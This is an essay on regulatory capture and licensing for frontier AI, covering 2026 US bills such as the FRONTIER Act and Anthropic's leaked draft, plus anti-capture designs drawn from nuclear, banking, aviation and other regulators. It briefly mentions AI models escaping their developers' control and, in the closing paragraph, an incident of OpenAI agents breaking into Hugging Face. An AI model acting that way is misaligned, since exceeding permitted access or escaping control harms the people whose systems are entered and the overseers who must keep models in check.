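The NRC wrote many of its rules for large water-cooled reactors. A company with another design may have to seek exemptions or persuade officials that a rule doesn't apply, which favours established technology even if the officials are neutral. AI rules written around today's training methods could do the same. *Law Proofing the Future* argues for general laws on fraud and injury over new rules for each technology, partly because such rules can lock in early designs. But general laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, so they are a poor substitute for licensing when the harm could be catastrophic.

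Licensing explains only part of the decline of American nuclear power. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and orders for reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to stricter rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy safety rules, so the effects of regulation and indirect expenses overlap. NuScale's first American project collapsed in 2023, after the NRC had certified its design, because the expected price of electricity had risen too far.

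There is little evidence that established reactor companies designed these rules to exclude newcomers, and the rules also forced those companies to make expensive changes to their own plants. Public fear, lawsuits by opponents and the agency's desire to avoid another accident explain its caution better than capture does.

Licensing doesn't always make reactors more expensive. Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported in 2016 that construction costs had fallen in South Korea, where companies built the same designs repeatedly. But in 2012 South Korea discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so low costs don't prove that a licensing regime is working well.

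### From calls for licences to the bills of 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Critics suspected him of trying to keep competitors out. If they were right, this was an attempt at entry-barrier capture, but it failed. Altman didn't keep asking for licences, and two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

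Two other bills pursued the idea, but neither became law. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz describes a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that would have created a federal agency with emergency powers over dangerous AI systems. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models required a licence even for sharing them with the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the restrictions on Mythos 5. This was the closest the United States had come to licensing a frontier model, and it lacked most of the safeguards that protect a licensing regime from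 abuse. Other developers had no published threshold or test to help them predict whether they would face similar controls. An official could easily hide favouritism towards one company in such a process.

Several bills would give the government clearer powers. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would require developers to let the National Security Agency evaluate powerful models before release. A bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Senate draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, but Stan reports that negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

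The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license evaluators rather than models. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing models. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it. This would give evaluators a good reason to report problems in writing. But the largest developers would still choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator could attract clients by being lenient.

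The text also lets the regulator raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the section on updating them gives it no power to lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing, only Congress could extend the law to cover it. Developers, meanwhile, could seek exemptions by lobbying the regulator to raise the thresholds.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

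Anthropic had been more favourable to government control in public. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a policy framework that Anthropic published earlier in 2026. The draft bill that Politico obtained in October included a power to block dangerous deployments, but made it hard to use.

| Question | US drug approval | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
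|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the product? | FDA scientists | Evaluators with a federal licence | Registered evaluators that certify themselves |
| Can the regulator set standards for the assessment? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can block the product? | The FDA | The Commerce Department, subject to court review | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who has the burden of proof? | The company | The government | The government |
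| What happens before anyone proves the case? | The drug stays off the market | The department can issue an order lasting 45 days | The model stays available |

The draft would let a court block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so they are a poor reason to prefer it. The two bills differ much more in their procedures.

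Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could act first and defend its decision afterwards. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the department made a fresh finding of danger. Anthropic's draft would apply only to imminent dangers, but its process is slow because the department would have to persuade a judge before acting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

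Safety advocates had further objections. Charlie Bullock expected evaluators without licences to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, as New York's garages did with emissions tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft required the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that anyway, though a developer's lawyers could exploit the omission. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI without letting the department write stronger rules later.

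An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the text put months-old proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company wanted because it was still working out whether they could become law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

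There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a licensing agency under political control could punish a developer for its opinions, as Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration suggest. But the FRONTIER Act also provides court review and puts the burden of proof on the government, so it offers much of the same protection without making officials wait while a dangerous model stays in use. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

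The draft is good evidence that Anthropic tried to shape the law at least partly in its own interest, but Congress hasn't adopted it, so it isn't evidence of capture. It also doesn't fit well with the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to exclude competitors, since cheap audits and a weak blocking power would help newcomers too. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the audit plan in the FRONTIER Act, so in this case Anthropic's rival publicly supported the stricter bill.

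Supporters of open models distrust Anthropic for a different reason. In July, before the leak, Nvidia organised a letter against restricting these models, and OpenAI and Google signed it after some hesitation. Anthropic, which has never released an open model, didn't sign when they did. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused it of opposing a ban while wanting to forbid everything that makes such models good. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because people who run them buy its chips.

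A developer that releases a model openly can't withdraw it later, so a regulator that insists on being able to revoke a licence may refuse to grant one. That would remove some of the cheapest competition to the established developers. Refusal could still be right for a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a licensing law would have to distinguish such models from the many harmless ones.

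### Who could afford a licence

No country has licensed frontier models long enough to show what it costs, but we can estimate a rough range from other licensing regimes. The FDA charged about $4.7 million in 2026 to review a drug application with clinical data, and the trials themselves cost far more. NuScale's reactor application cost about $500 million. An AI developer might spend an amount between these two, such as $50 million a year for 60 specialists at $500,000 each and $20 million of outside testing. The table compares these sums with three annual AI budgets. The first two budgets are the minimum annual spending, averaged over three years, that makes a developer "large" or "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

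| Cost of compliance | $333 million budget | $3.3 billion budget | $30 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.7 million | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| $50 million | 15% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 150% | 15% | 1.7% |

The biggest developers could afford even a nuclear-style application every year. A developer in the first column could pay the middle figure with difficulty but couldn't survive paying the highest. Established companies would also have less new work to do to comply. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed.

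Delay might hurt a newcomer more than fees would. A company spending $333 million a year would spend about $167 million during a six-month review, perhaps with nothing to sell, while an established developer could keep selling its previous model. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI regulator could do the same, but a waiver wouldn't shorten the review.

The FRONTIER Act tries to protect small developers by requiring licensed evaluators only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor saying that it focuses on a "handful of companies". This makes entry-barrier capture less likely, but a developer that had spent $20 billion and had almost no revenue would be exempt from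 both the evaluators and the annual audit, however dangerous its model. A full licensing regime could close this gap by basing exemptions on what developers' models can do instead of what the developers earn, but this would require testing the models first.

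## Regulator structures that have limited capture in other industries

Governments have tried to limit capture by taking promotional duties away from a safety regulator, giving it a rival, paying outsiders to oppose the industry, or shielding officials from politicians. They usually act after a disaster and seldom measure whether the change worked. The most convincing evidence comes from bank supervision and rewards for whistleblowers. The evidence that splitting an agency helps is weak, although governments often do it in response to scandal.

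### How to tell whether a design worked

To credit a regulator's design with limiting capture, we need to compare the regulator before and after it adopted the design, or compare regulators with and without it. We also need a measured outcome, such as injuries or prices, and a check on what else could explain the difference.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) add a third condition to the two-part test for capture, which is that the industry must have intended the change in policy. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. A regulator structure can therefore be worth having even if companies still get some of what they want.

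Reforms are hard to judge because they tend to follow accidents, when officials, companies and journalists all pay more attention than usual. Safety would probably improve for a while even if the government left the regulator's structure unchanged.

### Splitting the nuclear regulator

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing it of playing down its own scientists' doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission, giving its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and promotion work to another agency.

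Most of the safety staff moved to the NRC. In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the agency. The NRC became much stricter after the accident, and the accident explains that change better than the split does.

The split also did not end lenient decisions. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had dangerous cracks, and they drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year. The agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC no longer had any duty to promote nuclear power, but its inspector general concluded that officials had delayed the shutdown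 largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early.

Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The authority that replaced the agency in 2012 is outside that ministry, and the law limits its staff's ability to move back there. In 2024 the authority formally refused a reactor's restart for the first time, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under the site. The old agency might well have approved the restart, but the refusal may also reflect Japanese officials' much greater fear of an accident after Fukushima.

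### Splitting and rejoining the offshore regulator

The Minerals Management Service leased the US seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated the safety of their drilling. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of about 4.9 million barrels. A month later, the Interior Department decided to divide the agency. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that the department blamed the agency's conflicting missions.

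Some statistical evidence supports that diagnosis. For his book *Structured to Fail*, the public policy professor Christopher Carrigan matched 1,062 federal programmes to 144 agencies and averaged the programmes' performance scores from 2002 to 2008. Regulators with several missions scored 32% lower than other regulators, according to a review from the Cato Institute. But the executive branch graded its own programmes, and the scores measured how well agencies were run, not whether they favoured industry. Governments may also give several missions to agencies whose work is already difficult.

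Carrigan did not think mixed missions alone explained the offshore failure. Congress wanted more domestic oil and more revenue from leases, and the agency had nearly been abolished in the 1990s, so it had good reason to supply both. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same politicians. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan adds that earlier reform proposals would have combined the government's oil and gas functions instead of dividing them, mainly to improve tax collection.

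The separate safety bureau started badly. *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the bureau still used investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2011 the bureau had made its environmental staff report to headquarters so that regional managers focused on oil production couldn't overrule them. It reversed that change in 2015 without documenting a reason.

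The bureau later fixed most of these problems. It issued new procedures in 2017 and 2018, and 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* says the bureau eventually met all of GAO's criteria for restructuring its oversight. But in a report on old wells and platforms that companies had failed to remove, GAO found that the bureau rarely imposed fines and that its citations were essentially warnings.

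The lack of another disaster on the same scale doesn't show that the split worked. The old agency had one such disaster in 28 years. At that rate, the chance of having none during the nearly 15 years of separation would be about 59%.

In July 2026 the Interior Department put leasing and safety back together in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, blames the 2010 disaster mainly on companies' operational failures and says that having two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems. The order leaves revenue collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest. The department therefore accepts the argument for separating revenue collection but not for separating leasing from safety, even though the order also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" agenda.

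Former investigators have warned that the merger could harm safety oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*), and senior Democrats have asked for an inquiry (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Seven weeks after the order, the new agency's acting director announced a move to Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well. Separation cannot prevent this kind of conflict, though the move doesn't show that the director favoured the company.

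The merger also shows how easily a government can undo this kind of reform. One interior secretary split the agency by order, and a later one reunited it the same way. Congress separated the nuclear regulator by law, so only Congress could reverse that separation.

### Aviation: an independent investigator and a dependent certifier

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot write rules, license aircraft or fine anyone. Congress made it independent of the Transportation Department in 1974, partly so that it could criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. The FAA must answer the board's recommendations but may reject them.

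An airline would gain less from capturing an independent accident investigator, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, than from capturing the regulator, because the investigator can't approve anything. The investigator also has little reason to hide the regulator's mistakes. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board showed that the FAA's own data included more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when aircraft came too close near Reagan National Airport.

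From February 2009 until that collision, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person on board. Independent investigation probably contributed, but so did better engines, cockpit warnings and simulators. Airlines also lose customers when aircraft crash, so their interests are unusually close to the public's. The board's effect is hard to isolate because it has existed for most of the period of improvement and no similar country lacks such a body.

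The same system failed to prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who check their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. In both crashes, faulty sensor readings caused flight-control software to push the plane's nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about when that software could activate.

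A House of Representatives inquiry also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected, which is closer to capture than deceiving the regulator is. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the inquiry obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work perceived undue pressure. They had specialist knowledge that the agency lacked, but Boeing controlled their careers.

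Independent investigators could expose this problem only after people had died. In November 2019 the FAA announced that it alone would certify each new MAX as safe to fly, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the delegation rules. In September 2025 the FAA began sharing that work with Boeing again, with the two certifying planes in alternate weeks. If the agency publishes how many faults each side finds, outsiders could check whether Boeing's inspectors are more lenient than the FAA's.

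### Two sets of examiners at the same bank

The best evidence on having more than one regulator comes from a similar alternation in US banking. State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this to compare how the two treated the same bank. Because a bank couldn't choose the friendlier examiner, the bank's condition can't easily explain why one examiner was stricter than the other.

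The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of state banks with assets under $10 billion, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Each bank was examined every 12 or 18 months.

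Leniency seems to have been harmful. Banks whose state examiners were more lenient than the federal ones were more likely to become severely distressed. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their risks when federal examiners were in charge.

The cause is less certain. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues said that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. In the 2013 version, they instead emphasised concern for the local economy and shortages of staff and money, and found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. A state official may go easy on a struggling bank because local businesses need its loans. That can be a reasonable aim, and it is capture only if the bank's own influence produced it.

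Alternating between state and federal examiners limited how long a bank could go without a strict examiner and made the difference in strictness measurable, though it didn't make the state examiners strict. Local examiners may notice things that outsiders miss, but the study doesn't show that alternating is better than using federal examiners every time.

### Lenders that could choose their supervisor

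Having several regulators can be harmful if companies can choose between them. Before 2008, an American lender could change its federal supervisor by changing its legal form. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was known for leniency and was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised. Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of its revenue, according to a Senate inquiry. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, switched to the OTS in 2007.

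Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Countrywide sold itself to Bank of America that year. Another lender under the OTS, IndyMac, failed two months after an official let it backdate $18 million of new capital to make its accounts look healthier. Supervision went badly in these cases, but they don't show how much the choice of supervisor mattered, since lenders may have sought out the OTS because they were already weak.

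In a 2014 study of banks that switch supervisors, Marcelo Rezende of the Federal Reserve found that supervisors gave these banks better ratings than similar banks they already supervised. The banks that switched also failed more often than their ratings suggested. We would expect this if supervisors were competing for fees.

Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis and moved its lenders to other supervisors in 2011. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2022) used the closure to study how lenders responded to losing a lenient supervisor without choosing to. Supervision became stricter, yet the lenders increased their lending to small businesses by about 10% on average. The increase was largest among lenders with plenty of capital, especially those that changed how they were managed. The economy was also recovering, but that would have helped lenders the OTS had never supervised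 too. This is good evidence against the common warning that strict supervision must reduce useful business.

A company can also escape a strict regulator if a lenient one overrides it. Carpenter and Moss note that the OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) exempted the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that after the OCC did this in 2004, national banks made many more loans with penalties for early repayment in states that had restricted such penalties. Competing lenders then started offering riskier loans too. Federal preemption of state AI laws could have a similar effect if the national rules were weaker.

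### Moving examiners who work inside a bank

Some examiners work full-time inside the largest American banks. They learn how a complicated company operates, but they also see its staff every day and may start to share their views. Regulators try to limit this by moving the lead examiner to another bank, generally after about five years.

The evidence on this kind of rotation is thin. After the financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff for a confidential review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. One said that capture had begun within three weeks of their starting the job. If that is typical, moving people after five years won't prevent capture, but moving them every few months would probably leave nobody who understood the bank being supervised.

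A better safeguard may be to have an outside team check the same risk at several banks, as the Federal Reserve does with its stress tests. The resident examiner can stay long enough to learn about the bank, while colleagues with no ties to it can see whether the examiner has become unusually generous. METR's team inside Anthropic has the same difficulty as a resident examiner, but no comparable team reviews its conclusions.

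### Paying somebody to oppose the industry

A regulator usually hears from companies much more often than from the public. In a 1991 article, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group a formal role in regulation. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join negotiations with the company, and could take the company to court if the regulator did not.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that repeated dealings between a regulator and a company help them to cooperate, which can save both of them money and benefit the public, but also help them to trade favours. If a public interest group watched those dealings, the company would have to win over two bodies instead of one. The company might capture the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the group's place.

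A very aggressive group could also destroy useful cooperation by suing over every small breach. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised this risk. Their case is based mainly on game theory, not on measured results.

Coal mining provides some indirect evidence. Miners' representatives in the United States may accompany federal safety inspectors, and unions can train these representatives and protect them from retaliation. Alison Morantz found in 2013 that unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries than similar non-union mines, and the difference in deaths was even larger. She controlled for factors such as mine size, but unions may still have organised mines that were already safer. Unions also improve safety in other ways, so the inspections can't explain the whole difference.

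Most US states fund a consumer advocate, a public office that argues for customers when an electricity or gas company asks to raise its prices. The advocate can examine the company's figures and hire its own experts. Each customer would save too little to make arguing the case alone worthwhile, but the combined savings can be large. If a company has $10 billion of shareholders' capital, persuading the regulator to cut the allowed return by a tenth of a percentage point would save customers about $10 million a year, enough to pay for a sizeable office.

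Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller reported in 2014 that regulators allowed electricity companies lower returns in states with consumer advocates. Stephen Littlechild found in 2009 that settlements negotiated by Florida's consumer advocate accounted for most of the value of price cuts there from 1976 to 2002. In return, companies often got more freedom over how they earned their profits.

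These studies are better evidence than the nuclear or offshore cases because they compare many decisions and measure the result in money. Their weakness is that states that created advocates may already have been more sympathetic to consumers. The advocates show that an industry can have organised opposition, but the opposition's successes may not always serve the public, for example if a company responds to lower prices by neglecting its power lines.

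### Limiting contact with the tobacco industry

Some governments try to keep the industry away from officials. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, requires countries to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. Under guidelines adopted in 2008, officials should meet the industry only when strictly necessary for regulation, and should make those meetings public. Governments should also reject partnerships with tobacco companies and voluntary codes that the companies draft. More than 180 parties have joined the treaty. The United States signed it but has not ratified it.

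Countries have applied these rules unevenly. Gary Fooks and colleagues found in 2017 that many governments had adopted few of the recommended measures. Campaigners publish an index of tobacco industry interference in each country. It is useful for finding examples, but it relies on their own judgement of public reports. Smoking has declined in many countries, but taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws could explain that without any change in contact between officials and the industry. There is little good evidence that the contact rules reduced capture.

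The treaty's guidelines also assume that the tobacco industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. That assumption is much easier to defend for cigarettes than for AI, which can help doctors as well as criminals. A tobacco regulator already knows that smoking kills people, but an AI regulator that refused to meet developers would lose access to much of the information it needs.

The rule on publishing contacts would be easier to copy. If an AI agency had to publish a short record of every meeting with a developer and every change the developer requested, outsiders could check whether its decisions followed those requests. The records would need to leave out security details and trade secrets, and companies might still talk to officials informally. Even so, researchers studying capture in AI would have better evidence than newspaper reports.

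### Paying insiders to report

Employees often know about a violation long before a regulator does. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the government is a major customer and whistleblower rewards under the False Claims Act are common, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said that after exposing the fraud they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had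 lost responsibilities.

Whistleblower rewards also seem to deter fraud. In a 2022 study, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to the SEC's rewards with companies whose employees could already earn similar rewards under state laws. Accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies. Most other reforms of the period applied to both groups, so they are less likely to explain the difference.

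Whistleblower programmes make it more expensive for a company to silence everyone who holds proof against it. But a whistleblower can't force a regulator that is friendly to the company to act. The False Claims Act partly solves this by letting the whistleblower continue the case if the government declines to join it.

Existing AI laws offer much weaker incentives. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks but pays them nothing. Even a reward of 30% of the law's maximum $1 million penalty would be $300,000, a fifth of the average OpenAI employee's stock award. Several developers are now listed companies, and SEC rewards might already cover an employee who reports that a company misled investors about safety. Those rewards wouldn't cover reports of a dangerous decision that the company had described honestly, or one that didn't matter to investors.

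A fixed reward would avoid this dependence on fines. For example, a government might pay $5 million for proof that a developer had hidden a failed safety test, regardless of any fine. It would also need a secure way to receive the evidence, because a report about a dangerous model could contain dangerous information.

### Independence from politicians

Officials who are hard to fire should find it easier to refuse a company with powerful friends. For most of the past century, Congress gave members of many regulatory commissions fixed terms and let the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

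The record doesn't show that protection from political control prevented capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board had this protection, yet Stigler used it as an example of an agency that kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss consider it probably the closest to a proven case of capture in the United States, though they find the proof of the airlines' intent incomplete. Political control helped end the apparent capture. In 1977, President Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to lead the board, and Kahn supported opening the market to competition.

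Separate funding has a mixed record too. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, gave its director a five-year term, and funded it through the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the director at will. The separate funding protected the bureau from yearly budget fights only while its director wanted to spend the money. In February 2025, an acting director declined the next payment and told staff to stop most of their work. Congress later cut the maximum funding nearly in half.

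On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The 6–3 majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* held that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power. The Court doubted that protected officials are really free of politics, and said that escaping the president's control often just makes them more subservient to Congress.

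The ruling probably applies to dozens of other commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them on the government's behalf all count as executive power. A federal AI regulator that could license models or order them off the market would therefore have to answer to the president.

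The Federal Reserve is an exception. In a separate ruling on the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection because of the institution's distinct history, which a new AI agency would not have. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that governor Lisa Cook could stay in her job while her case continued.

Congress could still require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the other party. The Senate could also reject nominees. The Congressional Research Service warns that quorum and supermajority rules may make an agency slow or unable to act. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four of its six members to enforce the law, lost its quorum in 2025. An AI developer that wanted to avoid enforcement would benefit if its regulator did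 the same.

Presidential control can limit capture, because a new president can replace captured officials and voters know whom to blame for a disaster. But it also makes the president an especially valuable person for a wealthy donor to persuade, and a president can use the regulator to punish a company for political reasons. The ruling applies only to the federal government, so it doesn't stop a US state or the European Union from protecting its AI officials.

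### What a frontier AI regulator could copy

| Design | Strength of the evidence | Main difficulty in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separating promotion from safety | Weak | The same politicians and scarce experts serve both halves |
| Independent accident investigation | Moderate | Models may change before an investigation ends |
| A second examiner the company can't choose | Strong on differences in leniency | There are few models to compare |
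| Ending companies' choice of supervisor | Fairly strong | Developers mostly choose their own evaluators |
| Publicly funded opponents | Moderate | Safety has no agreed measure like a price |
| Limits on industry contact | Weak | Regulators need developers' knowledge |
| Whistleblower rewards | Fairly strong | State fines are too small to fund a useful reward |
| Protection from removal | Weak | The Supreme Court has mostly ruled it out for federal regulators |

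The easiest part of the banking design to copy is the compulsory second examiner. For AI, it would be better for two testers to examine the same model separately, and report before seeing each other's results, than to alternate between models. If five developers each released four models a year, alternating would give each tester only ten. If one then found serious problems in four models and the other in two, the difference could easily be chance. The British and American institutes have tested a model together, so having two testers examine the same model is practical, though they needed the developer's consent. Neither tester should depend on the developer for future work, for the same reason that Gujarat's plants should not choose their auditors.

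Industry fees also make a regulator more dependent on each company when there are few of them. A regulator funded entirely by equal fees from five developers would get 20% of its income from each, more than the OTS got from Washington Mutual. This dependence would be much less dangerous if the law fixed the fee and no developer could leave for another regulator.

A publicly funded opponent could work even without an agreed measure of safety, because its job would be to find faults in the developer's evidence. It would need staff with security clearance and access to the full test results. A single office might oppose rules that are too weak but support rules that shut out start-ups, so smaller developers should also have a right to be heard. Utility regulators can settle an argument about prices by splitting the difference, but an AI regulator can't sensibly compromise by allowing a partial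 release of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

AI accident investigation would need to be faster than in aviation, where a major inquiry often takes a year or more and the same aircraft may fly for decades. An AI investigator could publish urgent findings within weeks and a full report later. If it had no power to write rules or punish anyone, developers would have less reason to capture it. The Supreme Court has also left open whether Congress may protect officials who exercise no executive power, although an investigator that can compel companies to hand over records might not qualify. Such a body could learn from incidents like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but it would be little help if the first accident were catastrophic.
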